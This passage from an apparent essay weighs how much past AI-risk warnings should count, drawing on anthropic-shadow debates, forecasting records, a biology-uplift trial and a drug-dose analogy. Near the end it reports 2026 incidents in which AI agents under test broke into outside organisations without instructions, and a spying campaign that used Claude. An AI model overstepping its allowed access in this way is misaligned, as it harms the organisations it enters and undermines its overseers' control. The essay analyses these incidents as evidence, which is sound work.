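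Ord and colleagues go further and conclude that the safety report shouldn't have settled whether to switch the collider on. They suppose that society would accept an expected loss of up to 1,000 lives. Destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people, so if the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent to stay within that limit. They think it would be too bold to assume this without an argument.

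This is the weakest part of their case. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, and a mistake in a proof that pencils are harmless is no reason to fear pencils. Few proposed ways for a machine to destroy the Earth are real, so 0.15 percent may be too high. But a flaw in a safety argument for AI would be much more worrying, because builders are deliberately making systems more capable and already know that some of these systems deceive people.

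Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument might be wrong. But even if there is a 90 percent chance that readers should take safety reports at face value, the other 10 percent raises the estimate in the first example a hundredfold, from the report's one in a billion to about one in ten million.

### Whether survivors can trust their own record

Ord and colleagues also cite what they call a demonstrated flaw in the safety case for the RHIC, which nobody noticed until the collider had been running for five years. The case relied partly on the Earth and the Moon having survived billions of years of cosmic rays. In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees had used this survival to argue that colliders couldn't trigger *vacuum decay*, a collapse of empty space into a different state that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path.

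In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom objected that nobody could have observed anything except survival, because vacuum decay would have killed everyone if it had reached the Earth. This is an *observation selection effect*, a bias that arises because some outcomes would leave nobody to observe them.

Tegmark and Bostrom looked for evidence that avoided the problem. If such catastrophes were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, since life there would have had the best chance of evolving before a catastrophe. The Earth formed fairly late, about nine billion years after the Big Bang, so they concluded that the risk from colliders was below one in a trillion per year. Correcting the supposed flaw therefore revealed no danger, and the new estimate was lower than the original one for strangelets.

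The black hole argument avoids this problem because it relies on white dwarfs and neutron stars, and people would still be here to notice if such stars were missing. Vacuum decay is a harder case because it would destroy any observers it reached.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) extended the objection to natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and huge volcanic eruptions. It built on a model from *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković, 2007). The term *anthropic shadow* refers to the paper's disputed claim that past catastrophes look rarer than they really were because observers exist only where they survived.

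Their main example is an eruption like the one at Toba in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago, which according to one speculative hypothesis reduced humanity to around a thousand people. If there were 2,000 planets like ours, each with a one in two chance of such an eruption in a given period, about 1,000 would have no eruption. If people had a one in ten chance of surviving an eruption, they would survive on about 100 of the other 1,000. That would leave 1,100 inhabited planets, and only one in eleven of them would have an eruption in its past, although the true rate is one in two.

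The general formula uses P for the chance of the eruption and Q for the chance of surviving it. Among planets that still have observers, the share with an eruption in the past is:

PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

Ćirković and colleagues measure the bias by dividing the true chance, P, by this share. They call the result the *overconfidence parameter*:

(1 − P + PQ) ÷ Q

When P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, the parameter is 0.55 divided by 0.1, or 5.5. They take this to mean that such an eruption is 5.5 times as likely as people would estimate from the past. If Q were 0.01, the parameter would be 50.5, and it grows without limit as Q approaches zero. They conclude that we should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history for events that nobody could survive.

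They expect the bias to affect hazards that could have destroyed our ancestors and that scientists estimate mainly from evidence on Earth. Astronomers can partly avoid it for exploding stars by counting explosions in other galaxies. In *A Pin and a Balloon* (2022), Turchin accepts that the bias exists and calculates that in most plausible cases it shortens the Earth's expected habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100, which still leaves millions of years. He is more worried that a natural catastrophe may be long overdue, so that a small human action could set it off, as a pin bursts a balloon.

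### Jack, Jill and the dog

The arithmetic for the 2,000 planets correctly gives what survivors would probably see if the eruption rate were one half, but we need to know the probable rate given what we see. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that Ćirković and colleagues confused these two probabilities and did not count our survival as evidence.

If eruptions were frequent and usually fatal, people probably wouldn't have lasted this long. Our survival is therefore evidence that the rate is low. But our survival also means that the eruptions in our record probably understate the true rate, as Ćirković and colleagues say. Thomas claims that the two effects cancel out.

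Suppose that people have survived eleven periods, each with the same unknown chance of an eruption, and have found traces of one eruption. As before, the chance of surviving an eruption is one tenth. The table compares a rate of one half per period, which Ćirković and colleagues' correction would suggest, with a rate of one in eleven, which matches the record.

| Evidence | Probability if the rate is 1 in 2 | Probability if the rate is 1 in 11 | Likelihood ratio |
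|---|---|---|---|
| People survive all eleven periods | 0.14% | 39% | 281 in favour of 1 in 11 |
| They find one eruption, given that they survived | 39% | 9.9% | 3.9 in favour of 1 in 2 |
| Both | 0.054% | 3.9% | 72 in favour of 1 in 11 |

The second row shows the anthropic shadow. This effect is real, but the first row outweighs it, and the combined ratio is the same as if eruptions had never killed anyone.

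Thomas explains why with a story about a coin. Jacob flips it many times to find out how often it lands heads. Each time his dog, Gemma, sees heads, there is a known chance that she will bark, but she never does. Her silence suggests that there were few heads. But once Jacob has counted the heads, he learns nothing more about the coin from her silence, because the chance that she stays quiet depends only on how many heads she saw. In the same way, once we have counted the eruptions, we learn nothing more about how often they happen from knowing that none was fatal.

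One objection is that Jacob would still exist if the dog barked, whereas we wouldn't exist after a fatal eruption. In response, Thomas imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. Jill studies the Earth's geological record and finds a certain rate of eruptions, none of them fatal. She could have found a dead planet, so she can trust the record. Jack has the same record and knows the same facts about the Earth. They differ only in that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, which doesn't bear on how often volcanoes erupt. So if Jill should trust the record, Jack should too.

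Thomas suspects that the shadow seems plausible because Jack is like someone fishing with a net that has six-inch holes. She catches only big fish, but that is almost no evidence about the number of small ones. Thomas points out, however, that this depends on why she has that net. If somebody who knew the pond had designed the net to catch every fish there, the holes would be strong evidence that the pond had no small fish. Likewise, the fact that Jack is alive after so many generations is itself evidence about eruptions.

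Thomas applies the same reasoning to a 2019 estimate of natural extinction risk by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall. Our species' survival for about 200,000 years is about a million times more probable if the yearly risk of extinction is 1 in 100 million than if it is about 1 in 14,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues worried that this comparison might be misleading if humans needed a long time to become able to study their own past. Thomas replies that we learned from fossils and history how long humans took, so that length of time is evidence like any other.

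Toby Crisford had reached much the same conclusion in an earlier forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*. He imagines two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives, then must choose a gun for a second round. Players who keep the same gun have about a 50 percent chance of surviving both rounds, while those who switch have about 1 in 1,000, because they are certain to use the dangerous gun once. Anyone betting on the players would therefore bet on those who treat their survival as evidence that they picked the safer gun.

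I find Thomas's argument convincing on the main point, but it depends on one assumption that he calls controversial. An eruption changes how many people will ever live, and philosophers disagree about whether that should affect how people reason about their own existence. Thomas thinks that beliefs should match known chances in ordinary situations. Others start from more general rules, so we also need to check whether the shadow still appears under those rules.

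### Two ways of reasoning about one's own existence

Under the *self-sampling assumption*, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers who ever exist. Under the *self-indication assumption*, they should also treat their own existence as evidence for possible worlds with more observers.

The economist Philip Trammell compared the two in the discussion under Rose's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), a forum post about Thomas's paper. Suppose the yearly risk of an extinction-causing eruption is either 1/2 or 1/10, and both are equally likely at first. The world lasts at most two years, with one observer in each year. If someone finds themselves alive in the second year, how likely is it now that the risk is 1/2?

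Suppose there are 2,000 such worlds, 1,000 with each risk. People survive the first year in 500 of the high-risk worlds and 900 of the low-risk ones. Of the 1,400 worlds where people survive, 500 are high-risk, so the probability of high risk falls from 1/2 to 5/14, or about 36 percent.

Half of the high-risk worlds reach the second year, and under self-sampling an observer in one of those has a one in two chance of being the second-year observer. The probability of being in the second year is therefore 1/4 if the risk is high and 9/10 times 1/2, or 9/20, if it is low. Dividing 1/4 by their sum gives a 5/14 probability that the risk is high. Under self-indication, worlds with two observers count double, which cancels the one in two chance. The two cases are then weighted 1/2 and 9/10, and the answer is again 5/14.

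Under a full anthropic shadow, surviving the first year would teach us nothing, and the probability that the risk is high would stay at 1/2. To get that result, Trammell had to invent a third rule, which he didn't think anyone endorsed. The rule first picks a year at random, then picks among the worlds that have an observer in that year, without lowering the probability that the risk is high.

The two standard rules sometimes give different probabilities, as the table shows. Each figure is the probability that someone alive in the second year would assign, under that rule, to the risk being 1/2.

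| Setting | Self-sampling | Self-indication |
|---|---|---|
| One planet, at most two years | 35.7% | 35.7% |
| One planet, at most three years | 39.8% | 35.7% |
| Two planets, at most two years | 38.5% | 35.7% |

Trammell worked out the three-year case. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, raised the two-planet case and suggested that the shadow reappears there. With two planets, a catastrophe on one leaves observers on the other, so someone alive in the second year can't be sure how many observers there are. Finnveden said that the gap between the rules would grow somewhat with more planets but never become very large. It would disappear if the universe contained high-risk and low-risk planets in equal proportions.

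Trammell replied that the gap came instead from the *doomsday argument*. According to this argument, people who find themselves early in history should expect history to be short, because a larger share of observers live early if it ends soon. In the one-planet, two-year case, self-sampling makes someone in the first year 58 percent confident that the risk is high, before any evidence of survival. Surviving the year removes that extra pessimism and also lowers the estimate in the ordinary way. With two planets or a possible third year, some of the extra pessimism remains. People still learn from survival that the risk is probably lower, just as they would learn from a dry spell that rain is rare.

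Finnveden wrote that he found this compelling, but he wondered whether a narrower choice of observers could produce a real shadow, for example if people compared themselves only with others living at the same stage of their civilisation's history. Both thought it probably could, but Finnveden considered this a strange choice, and neither found an argument for it in the 2010 paper. Crisford had come to a similar conclusion, adding that it isn't clear what "the same stage" would mean for life on other planets.

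Another participant, Will Howard, tried to show that the shadow should at least affect decisions. In his game, a player draws balls from a jar and dies if one comes out red. After many safe draws, the player must either draw again or accept a fixed 10 percent chance of death. Howard argued that any player who reached this choice would have been lucky, and so should distrust their experience. He then wrote a simulation, found that players did best when they learned from the safe draws in the ordinary way, and withdrew his argument.

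Philosophers still dispute how people should reason about their own existence. But the anthropic shadow argument depends on an unusual rule that its defenders haven't justified, so the view that survival is evidence of safety is better supported.

### What the dispute changes for AI

The fact that we survived doesn't distort most of the historical record, because limited harms leave plenty of people to record what happened. This was true of coffee, the Comet and saccharin. People may remember failed warnings more easily than true ones, but that bias has nothing to do with who survived.

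The dispute does affect Freitas-Groff's count of inventions that might have caused extinction but didn't. On Thomas's view, surviving them all is good evidence against a high extinction rate. Under a full shadow, it would be no evidence. People would be left with whatever rate they believed before counting, and would have no new reason to think inventions are dangerous.

The lesson of the collider alarm also depends partly on this dispute. If Thomas is right, the Earth's long survival under cosmic rays was good evidence all along, and what Ord and colleagues called a demonstrated flaw was not a flaw. Their formula would still hold, since it doesn't depend on that example.

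Both sides have very little evidence to work with on AI. Ćirković and colleagues list AI among the dangers that people create, about which deep history generally provides little evidence. Thomas also writes that we don't have much to go on for catastrophes caused by a new technology. Trammell's survivor learns something because the risk was present in the first year, but in humanity's 200,000 years no AI system more capable than people at nearly everything has ever operated, so surviving those years is not a test of such systems. Surviving the years since ChatGPT appeared is evidence about the systems released in those years. How far that evidence extends to stronger systems depends on whether they would fail in the same ways.

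A permanent loss of control to AI wouldn't necessarily fall within the shadow, because people might live through it and know that it had happened. Nobody has recorded such an event, and we can be fairly sure that none has gone unrecorded, because nobody has yet built a system that could have caused one. Jill, watching from Mars with no selection effect, would therefore have no more evidence than Jack about what happens when somebody builds one.

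## Warnings about what AI can do and warnings about the harm it will do

People have warned for years about AI systems much weaker than the ones that might cause a catastrophe, and enough time has passed to check whether a few of those warnings were right. A 2019 warning about AI is a closer comparison for the next AI warning than an old warning about coffee is.

People who warn about AI often make two kinds of claim at once. A *capability warning* is a claim that AI systems will be able to do something specific by a given time. A *harm warning* is a claim that a capability will cause damage of a certain kind and size. For example, "AI will be able to write convincing fake news" is a capability warning, while "AI-written fake news will decide an election" is a harm warning. The harm warning can be false even if the capability warning is true.

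### From capability to damage

A harm warning comes true only if four things happen:

1. AI systems gain the capability.
2. Someone uses it to do harm, or a system uses it in a way nobody asked for.
3. The defences fail.
4. The damage is as serious as the warning said.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert is 90 percent sure that AI systems will soon be able to break into company networks. If they can, there is a 60 percent chance of a large attack. The defences have a 30 percent chance of failing in such an attack, and if they fail, there is a 20 percent chance of a national emergency. Multiplying the four gives about a 3 percent chance of an emergency. The expert is probably right about the capability, but anyone who predicts the emergency is probably wrong. If the capability arrives, that chance rises only to 3.6 percent.

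Both camps can think the record supports them, because people who worry about AI remember capabilities that arrived earlier than expected, while people who dismiss the worry remember predicted damage that never came. Being good at predicting what AI can do is weak evidence of being good at predicting the harm it will do, and vice versa.

The later steps may not stay unlikely, though. A system that is much better at breaking in will also get past more defences and do more damage once inside. If a stronger system doubled the chances at steps 3 and 4, the expert's estimate would rise from 3.6 percent to 14.4 percent. Much of the dispute about catastrophe is over how the chances of those later steps change as AI improves.

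### How the capability warnings have done

Coding tests give some of the clearest evidence, because somebody recorded forecasts before the results came in. When *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a test made of problems from programming competitions, was introduced in 2025, the best AI model solved 53 percent of the medium problems and none of the hard ones.

In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the 2022 tournament, asked a panel of experts how well the best model would do on the hard problems. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent, about five years earlier than the median expert had forecast. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress,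 and that experts and superforecasters had also underestimated AI on three older tests.

The jump was smaller than it sounds. A reader pointed out under the post that the set had only 15 hard problems. When the institute asked its question, the top four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five. The median forecast of 14 percent meant about two problems, so the experts were off by three.

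Other forecasts did better. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, checked a survey of predictions for 2025 and found that the median prediction was about right on two tests and fairly close on two more. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. Epoch AI suspects that some forecasters went by how hard the test seemed instead of extending the existing trend.

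Some warnings about what AI can do came too early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would obviously read scans better than they did. Ten years later hospitals still employ radiologists, and many want more of them.

Two recent warnings about AI capability are still unresolved. In spring 2026, forecasters estimated how long a software task, measured by how long it takes an expert, AI could complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that experts, superforecasters and the public all gave medians between 3 and 4 hours, up from the 1.5 hours AI could manage at the time of the survey. The groups differed more on when AI would complete tasks of eight hours or longer. The median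 superforecaster expected this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the public by 2037.

The other open warning is that AI will speed up its own development. In November METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR's researchers attributed much of the gain to help from AI. Amodei says that models can't yet build their successors without people, so this warning has only partly come true.

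In the past two years, forecasters have more often underestimated than overestimated AI's progress on tests. Someone who dismissed the warning about AI catastrophe in 2022 because they thought such capabilities were decades away would need a different reason now. But tests measure only what AI can do, which is the first step toward harm.

### Harm warnings that failed

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs. OpenAI released only a much smaller version at first because it feared that people would use the full one to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. By August two graduate students had built and released their own copy. OpenAI released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

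OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 is the favourite example of people who think AI companies cry wolf. The warning was wrong mostly about what the model could do, since GPT-2 wandered off the subject and contradicted itself. People now use much better systems for the spam and impersonation that OpenAI described, so the warning was roughly right about GPT-2's successors and more premature than baseless.

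The fear about the 2024 elections came closer to being realized before it failed, because the capability existed and somebody used it. In January of that year, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk for the next two years, citing AI and the many upcoming elections. That month, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the primary.

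But the damage was small, and people who wanted to mislead voters already had cheaper ways to do it. In December 2024 Clegg, still at Meta, wrote that AI content had made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its platforms during the major elections. Meta had an interest in reporting a low figure, but the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, counted only 16 AI fakes that went viral during the British general election and found no sign that they had affected the result. Romania did annul a presidential election that December, but the evidence mainly concerned a coordinated campaign on TikTok.

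The most careful test of a harm warning is in biology, where governments and AI companies fear that chatbots will help untrained people make a dangerous virus. Chatbots seemed capable enough, since OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). But a chatbot that answers such questions well may still not be much use to a novice in the lab.

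*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices do hands-on laboratory work. From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked in four-hour sessions over eight weeks. All could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from three AI companies, without the usual safety filters. Everyone had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus, with nobody teaching them. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

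Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference could easily be due to chance, and it is no evidence that AI helped people finish.

The people with AI did do better at the intermediate stages. They were ahead at 21 of 22 steps and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. They had more trouble with the DNA, where the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. During the study, the AI users lost confidence that AI was helping, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

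So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Their best estimate, pooled across all the tasks, is that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

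The trial is therefore strong evidence against large effects but hardly any evidence against small ones. If 27 percent of novices with AI could do the work, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would be about one in a million. If 10 percent could, about twice the observed rate, the chance would be about one in nine.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the trial's results. The median forecast was 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it. The superforecasters were closest, with 8 and 16 percent, and the virologists were furthest off, with 30 and 40 percent. So the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts underestimated AI on a coding test and overestimated how well beginners would do with it in the lab.

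*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, helps explain the gap. It cites another study, whose tasks were all on a computer, in which novices using AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those using only the internet. AI apparently helps beginners much more with analysis than with handling cells and liquids, so in the trial described above, its capability didn't carry over when people tried to use it.

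Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to estimate the chance that a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or cost $1 trillion. After they learned the results, the median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Of the 65 people who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. If a future trial found that 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without, the median would be 0.7 percent. That fivefold increase in novices' success would only roughly double the original forecast, because an outbreak also requires somebody who wants to cause one and defences that fail.

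The trial is evidence only about the models of mid-2025, and companies released four new leading models while it was running. METR notes that the trial tested only the danger of a novice working alone. Whether AI helps a team of experts design something new is a separate question that is harder to test. The trial is therefore evidence against the claim that chatbots had already made novices dangerous by mid-2025, but whether later chatbots will do so remains an open question.

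### Harm warnings that came true

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to try to spy on about thirty companies and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work. The company banned the accounts, warned the organisations and told the authorities, but named no victims and published no estimate of their losses. Some security researchers complained that it had published too little for anyone to check its claims.

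People had long warned that spies and criminals would use AI for hacking, so the first three steps they predicted had now happened. The model's mistakes, such as output that labeled public information as secret, probably limited the damage.

The incidents of 2026 were stranger because nobody had asked the AI systems to attack the organisations they entered. Companies had been testing *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, in hacking exercises, and the agents went beyond the exercises. The table is based on the list in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* and an Associated Press report on the American government websites.

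| Disclosed in 2026 | Company | What its agents did |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Broke into three organisations during tests |
| 5 August | Meta | Broke into another company during a test |
| 18 September | Google | Broke into three companies during a test the previous May |
| 25 September | OpenAI | Went beyond their instructions on American government websites |

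The reported damage was limited. Condon (2026) writes in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the agents seem to have disclosed no private information. In one case, they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere, which nobody had told them to do. The Department of Education found no evidence of impact on its website or databases. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into the department's site, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed this.

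The companies stopped some of their own work in response. OpenAI paused part of its training after the Hugging Face attack, ABC News reported in August (*OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026). Anthropic then temporarily halted some *reinforcement learning*, the stage in which a model practises tasks and a reward signal reinforces its successes (Nolan, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). In late September OpenAI paused training of its latest models, its second halt in three months, and said it expected to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged. A few days later it called off the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns.

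Anthropic's six-week delay in November was different, since Amodei said no incident had prompted it. The company has also withheld new frontier models from general release and fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people AI should become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Neither man has said that OpenAI will stop at a particular point.

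| Warning | Did the capability exist? | Did anyone use it? | Did defences fail? | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 will flood the internet with fakes (2019) | Barely | Hardly | Unknown | None known |
| AI fakes will distort elections (2024) | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Little |
| Chatbots will let novices make viruses (2025 trial) | On written tests | Novices gained little | Not tested | None |
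| Spies will use AI for hacking (2025) | Yes | Yes | In a few cases | No public figure |
| AI agents will attack without instructions (2026) | Yes | The agents did | At several organisations | Limited so far |

The cases in the table are well-known examples, not a representative sample, so the share that came true can't be used to estimate how often warnings come true. They do show how warnings can fail. In the earlier rows, the systems were too weak or people had little use for them, while in the later rows the harm happened but was limited.

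### The patient who kept raising the dose

Many people conclude from this history that the next model will be safe, because experts called each earlier one dangerous and nothing terrible happened. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post about Anthropic's November delay, makes a version of this complaint: "I have heard this song since 2019." The blogger mostly doubts the company's motives, and points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check when training was due to start or when it will. He also mentions that one of his own coding agents twice ignored a rule he had written in capital letters.

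The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander answered the general argument in "Against the Generalized Anti-Caution Argument" (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2024). He imagines a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor warns against taking 100 milligrams because nobody knows whether it is safe, then warns against 250 and later 500. The patient takes each dose and is fine. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies.

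Alexander concludes that if something is bound to happen eventually, warning that it might happen now doesn't count as a failed prediction. He applies this to AI by imagining critics who mock safety researchers for worrying about each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model.

Suppose the doctor thinks the smallest deadly dose could be 100, 250, 500 or 1,000 milligrams, with a 20 percent chance for each and a 20 percent chance that none of them is deadly. The patient is more optimistic and thinks the chance is 5 percent for each dose and 80 percent that none is deadly.

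| Doses already safe | Doctor: next dose kills | Doctor: all four doses are harmless | Patient: next dose kills | Patient: all four doses are harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 5% | 80% |
| 100 mg | 25% | 25% | 5.3% | 84% |
| 100 and 250 mg | 33% | 33% | 5.6% | 89% |
| 100, 250 and 500 mg | 50% | 50% | 5.9% | 94% |

Each safe dose gives both people good reason to be more confident that the drug is harmless, but neither should think the next dose is any safer than the last one seemed. By the fourth dose, the patient is 94 percent sure that the drug is harmless, yet faces a slightly higher risk than on the first.

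The result depends on assuming that the danger is spread evenly over the doses. If the doctor had expected nearly all of the risk at 100 milligrams, surviving that dose would have been very reassuring. Similarly, a safe AI model is good evidence about the next one only if the danger should have appeared by now. Some people expect the danger to begin only when AI exceeds human ability in all areas, so the safety of GPT-2 is almost no evidence against their view.

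### When early alarms should cost credibility

Readers of the essay raised a good objection on Astral Codex Ten. They asked when the doctor should admit that the drug is harmless, if it really is harmless at any dose. Alexander's lesson, taken too far, would let the doctor go on warning forever.

One reader answered with the example of somebody who is 99 percent sure that an event will happen within the next 1,000 days and thinks each day equally likely. After one day without the event, that person's confidence should barely fall. After 990 days, it should have fallen to about 50 percent, because only a hundredth of the original chance is left. Another reader compared this to waiting for a bus, which is probably on its way if it is three minutes late but has probably been cancelled if it is an hour late.

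The absence of a predicted event counts against the person who warned of it only if there was a date by which it should have happened. For AI, it isn't even obvious how to measure that deadline. A reader suggested time, computing power or the quantity of training data, and each would give a different point at which the person should concede.

A failed alarm should also count more against the person who raised it if they were more confident. Suppose a doctor gives each dose of a drug a 5 percent chance of killing the patient. Three safe doses are then 86 percent probable, so they favour a rival who called the drug harmless by a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. The ratio would be 8 if the doctor had said 50 percent and 1,000 if the doctor had said 90 percent, in which case the doctor's later warnings would deserve little attention.

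Applying this to AI would require knowing how likely the warners thought harm from each model was, and they often gave no number. OpenAI said in 2019 that people *could* misuse GPT-2, which suggests a probability closer to 5 percent than to 90. One reader of Alexander's essay asked critics to name any prediction about AI danger that events had falsified, and complained that people claimed such failures without links. Another replied that no event could refute the warnings about superhuman AI, comparing them to the biblical day and hour that no man knows.

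If that reader is right, the worriers can't claim much support when a model turns out to be dangerous in some minor way, because no number of safe models would have counted against their warnings. Warnings from someone who warned about every model would be as uninformative as denials from a company that denies every danger. If a person warns about 99 percent of dangerous models and 95 percent of safe ones, each warning has a likelihood ratio of 1.04, which makes it very weak evidence of danger.

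Mazur noted that governments that raise false alarms also lose credibility they will need later. The same must be true of AI companies, whose warnings about GPT-2 still come up seven years later. Anyone who issues a warning can limit the damage by saying in advance which ability would be dangerous and what would show the warning was wrong.

False alarms about earlier AI systems are a reason to trust the people who raised them less, but they aren't a reason to think the next system is safe. An unreliable warning leaves us with whatever we would have believed without it, and a system much more capable than the last one deserves some caution even without a warning.

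Alexander's comparison has a weakness that favours the sceptics, because society may get better at handling AI, while the patient in his story gets no better at surviving the drug. One reader argued that enough people with practice in stopping misuse of one generation of AI could probably stop a bad actor with a model trained with ten times the computing power. Another asked whether enough people with a Tyrannosaurus could stop someone with Godzilla, and doubted that all the weaker systems would be trustworthy or on the same side. Anthropic found the AI-run spying campaign and shut it down, which gives the first reader some support.

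### What the incidents are evidence of

Alexander had used Fidel Castro as an example of a death that was certain to come on an unknown date. In another comment under the essay, a reader pointed out that cancer usually gives months of notice. If doctors have just examined an old man and found no cancer, his chance of dying of it next month is much lower than the average for his age. Similarly, whether the quiet years before 2026 were reassuring about AI depends on whether a catastrophe would have early signs.

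Sceptics and worriers disagree about whether the incidents of 2026 are such symptoms. Sceptics see them as the small, correctable failures that LeCun said would come before any large one. Most happened during tests, often because somebody had set the test up wrongly. Meta, for example, blamed a "misconfiguration". The intrusions did little damage, and the companies halted training and strengthened their safeguards. Even thezvi, a critic of Anthropic's precautions, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, apart from the economic and social effects.

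The rate of failure was also low. Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing 141,000 test runs, a rate of one in 47,000 if each came from a single run. The same rate can support concern, because companies run agents on a very large scale, and a million more runs would produce about 21 more break-ins.

The worriers also care about who noticed these incidents and when. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its own AI was responsible. Google's break-ins happened in May, and the company disclosed them in September after the Wall Street Journal asked. Huang and Zuckerberg assume that a company will see a problem in time and stop. The companies did stop in these cases, but some found out late, even though the systems weren't trying very hard to hide.

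The incidents are evidence that a catastrophe is coming only to the extent that they are more probable if one is coming than if it isn't. Suppose there was an 80 percent chance of seeing incidents like these by 2026 if people are going to lose control of AI, and a 50 percent chance if they aren't, since new technology usually has some failures. The likelihood ratio is then 1.6, and a reader who gave the AI warning a 20 percent chance of being true would raise that to about 29 percent. These numbers are invented, but a ratio much larger than 2 would be hard to justify, because the sceptics also expected small failures.

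The incidents are much stronger evidence against some narrower claims. They disprove the idea that AI systems do only what people tell them to, and the idea that builders could reliably contain test systems. They are weaker evidence against LeCun's view that AI will become safe through correction.

These cases can't show whether a more capable system would cause a catastrophe, since no agent involved had the means to cause one. But people can check whether the companies' fixes work. If they do, the same kinds of break-in should become rarer even as agents become more capable, and the companies should find the remaining ones within hours. If stronger agents keep getting out in new ways, or outsiders keep noticing first, the later steps between capability and harm are getting easier to pass. OpenAI's second pause doesn't yet show which is happening, because the government-website incidents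 it had just disclosed dated from the summer, and some of them may have happened before the fixes that followed the attack on Hugging Face.
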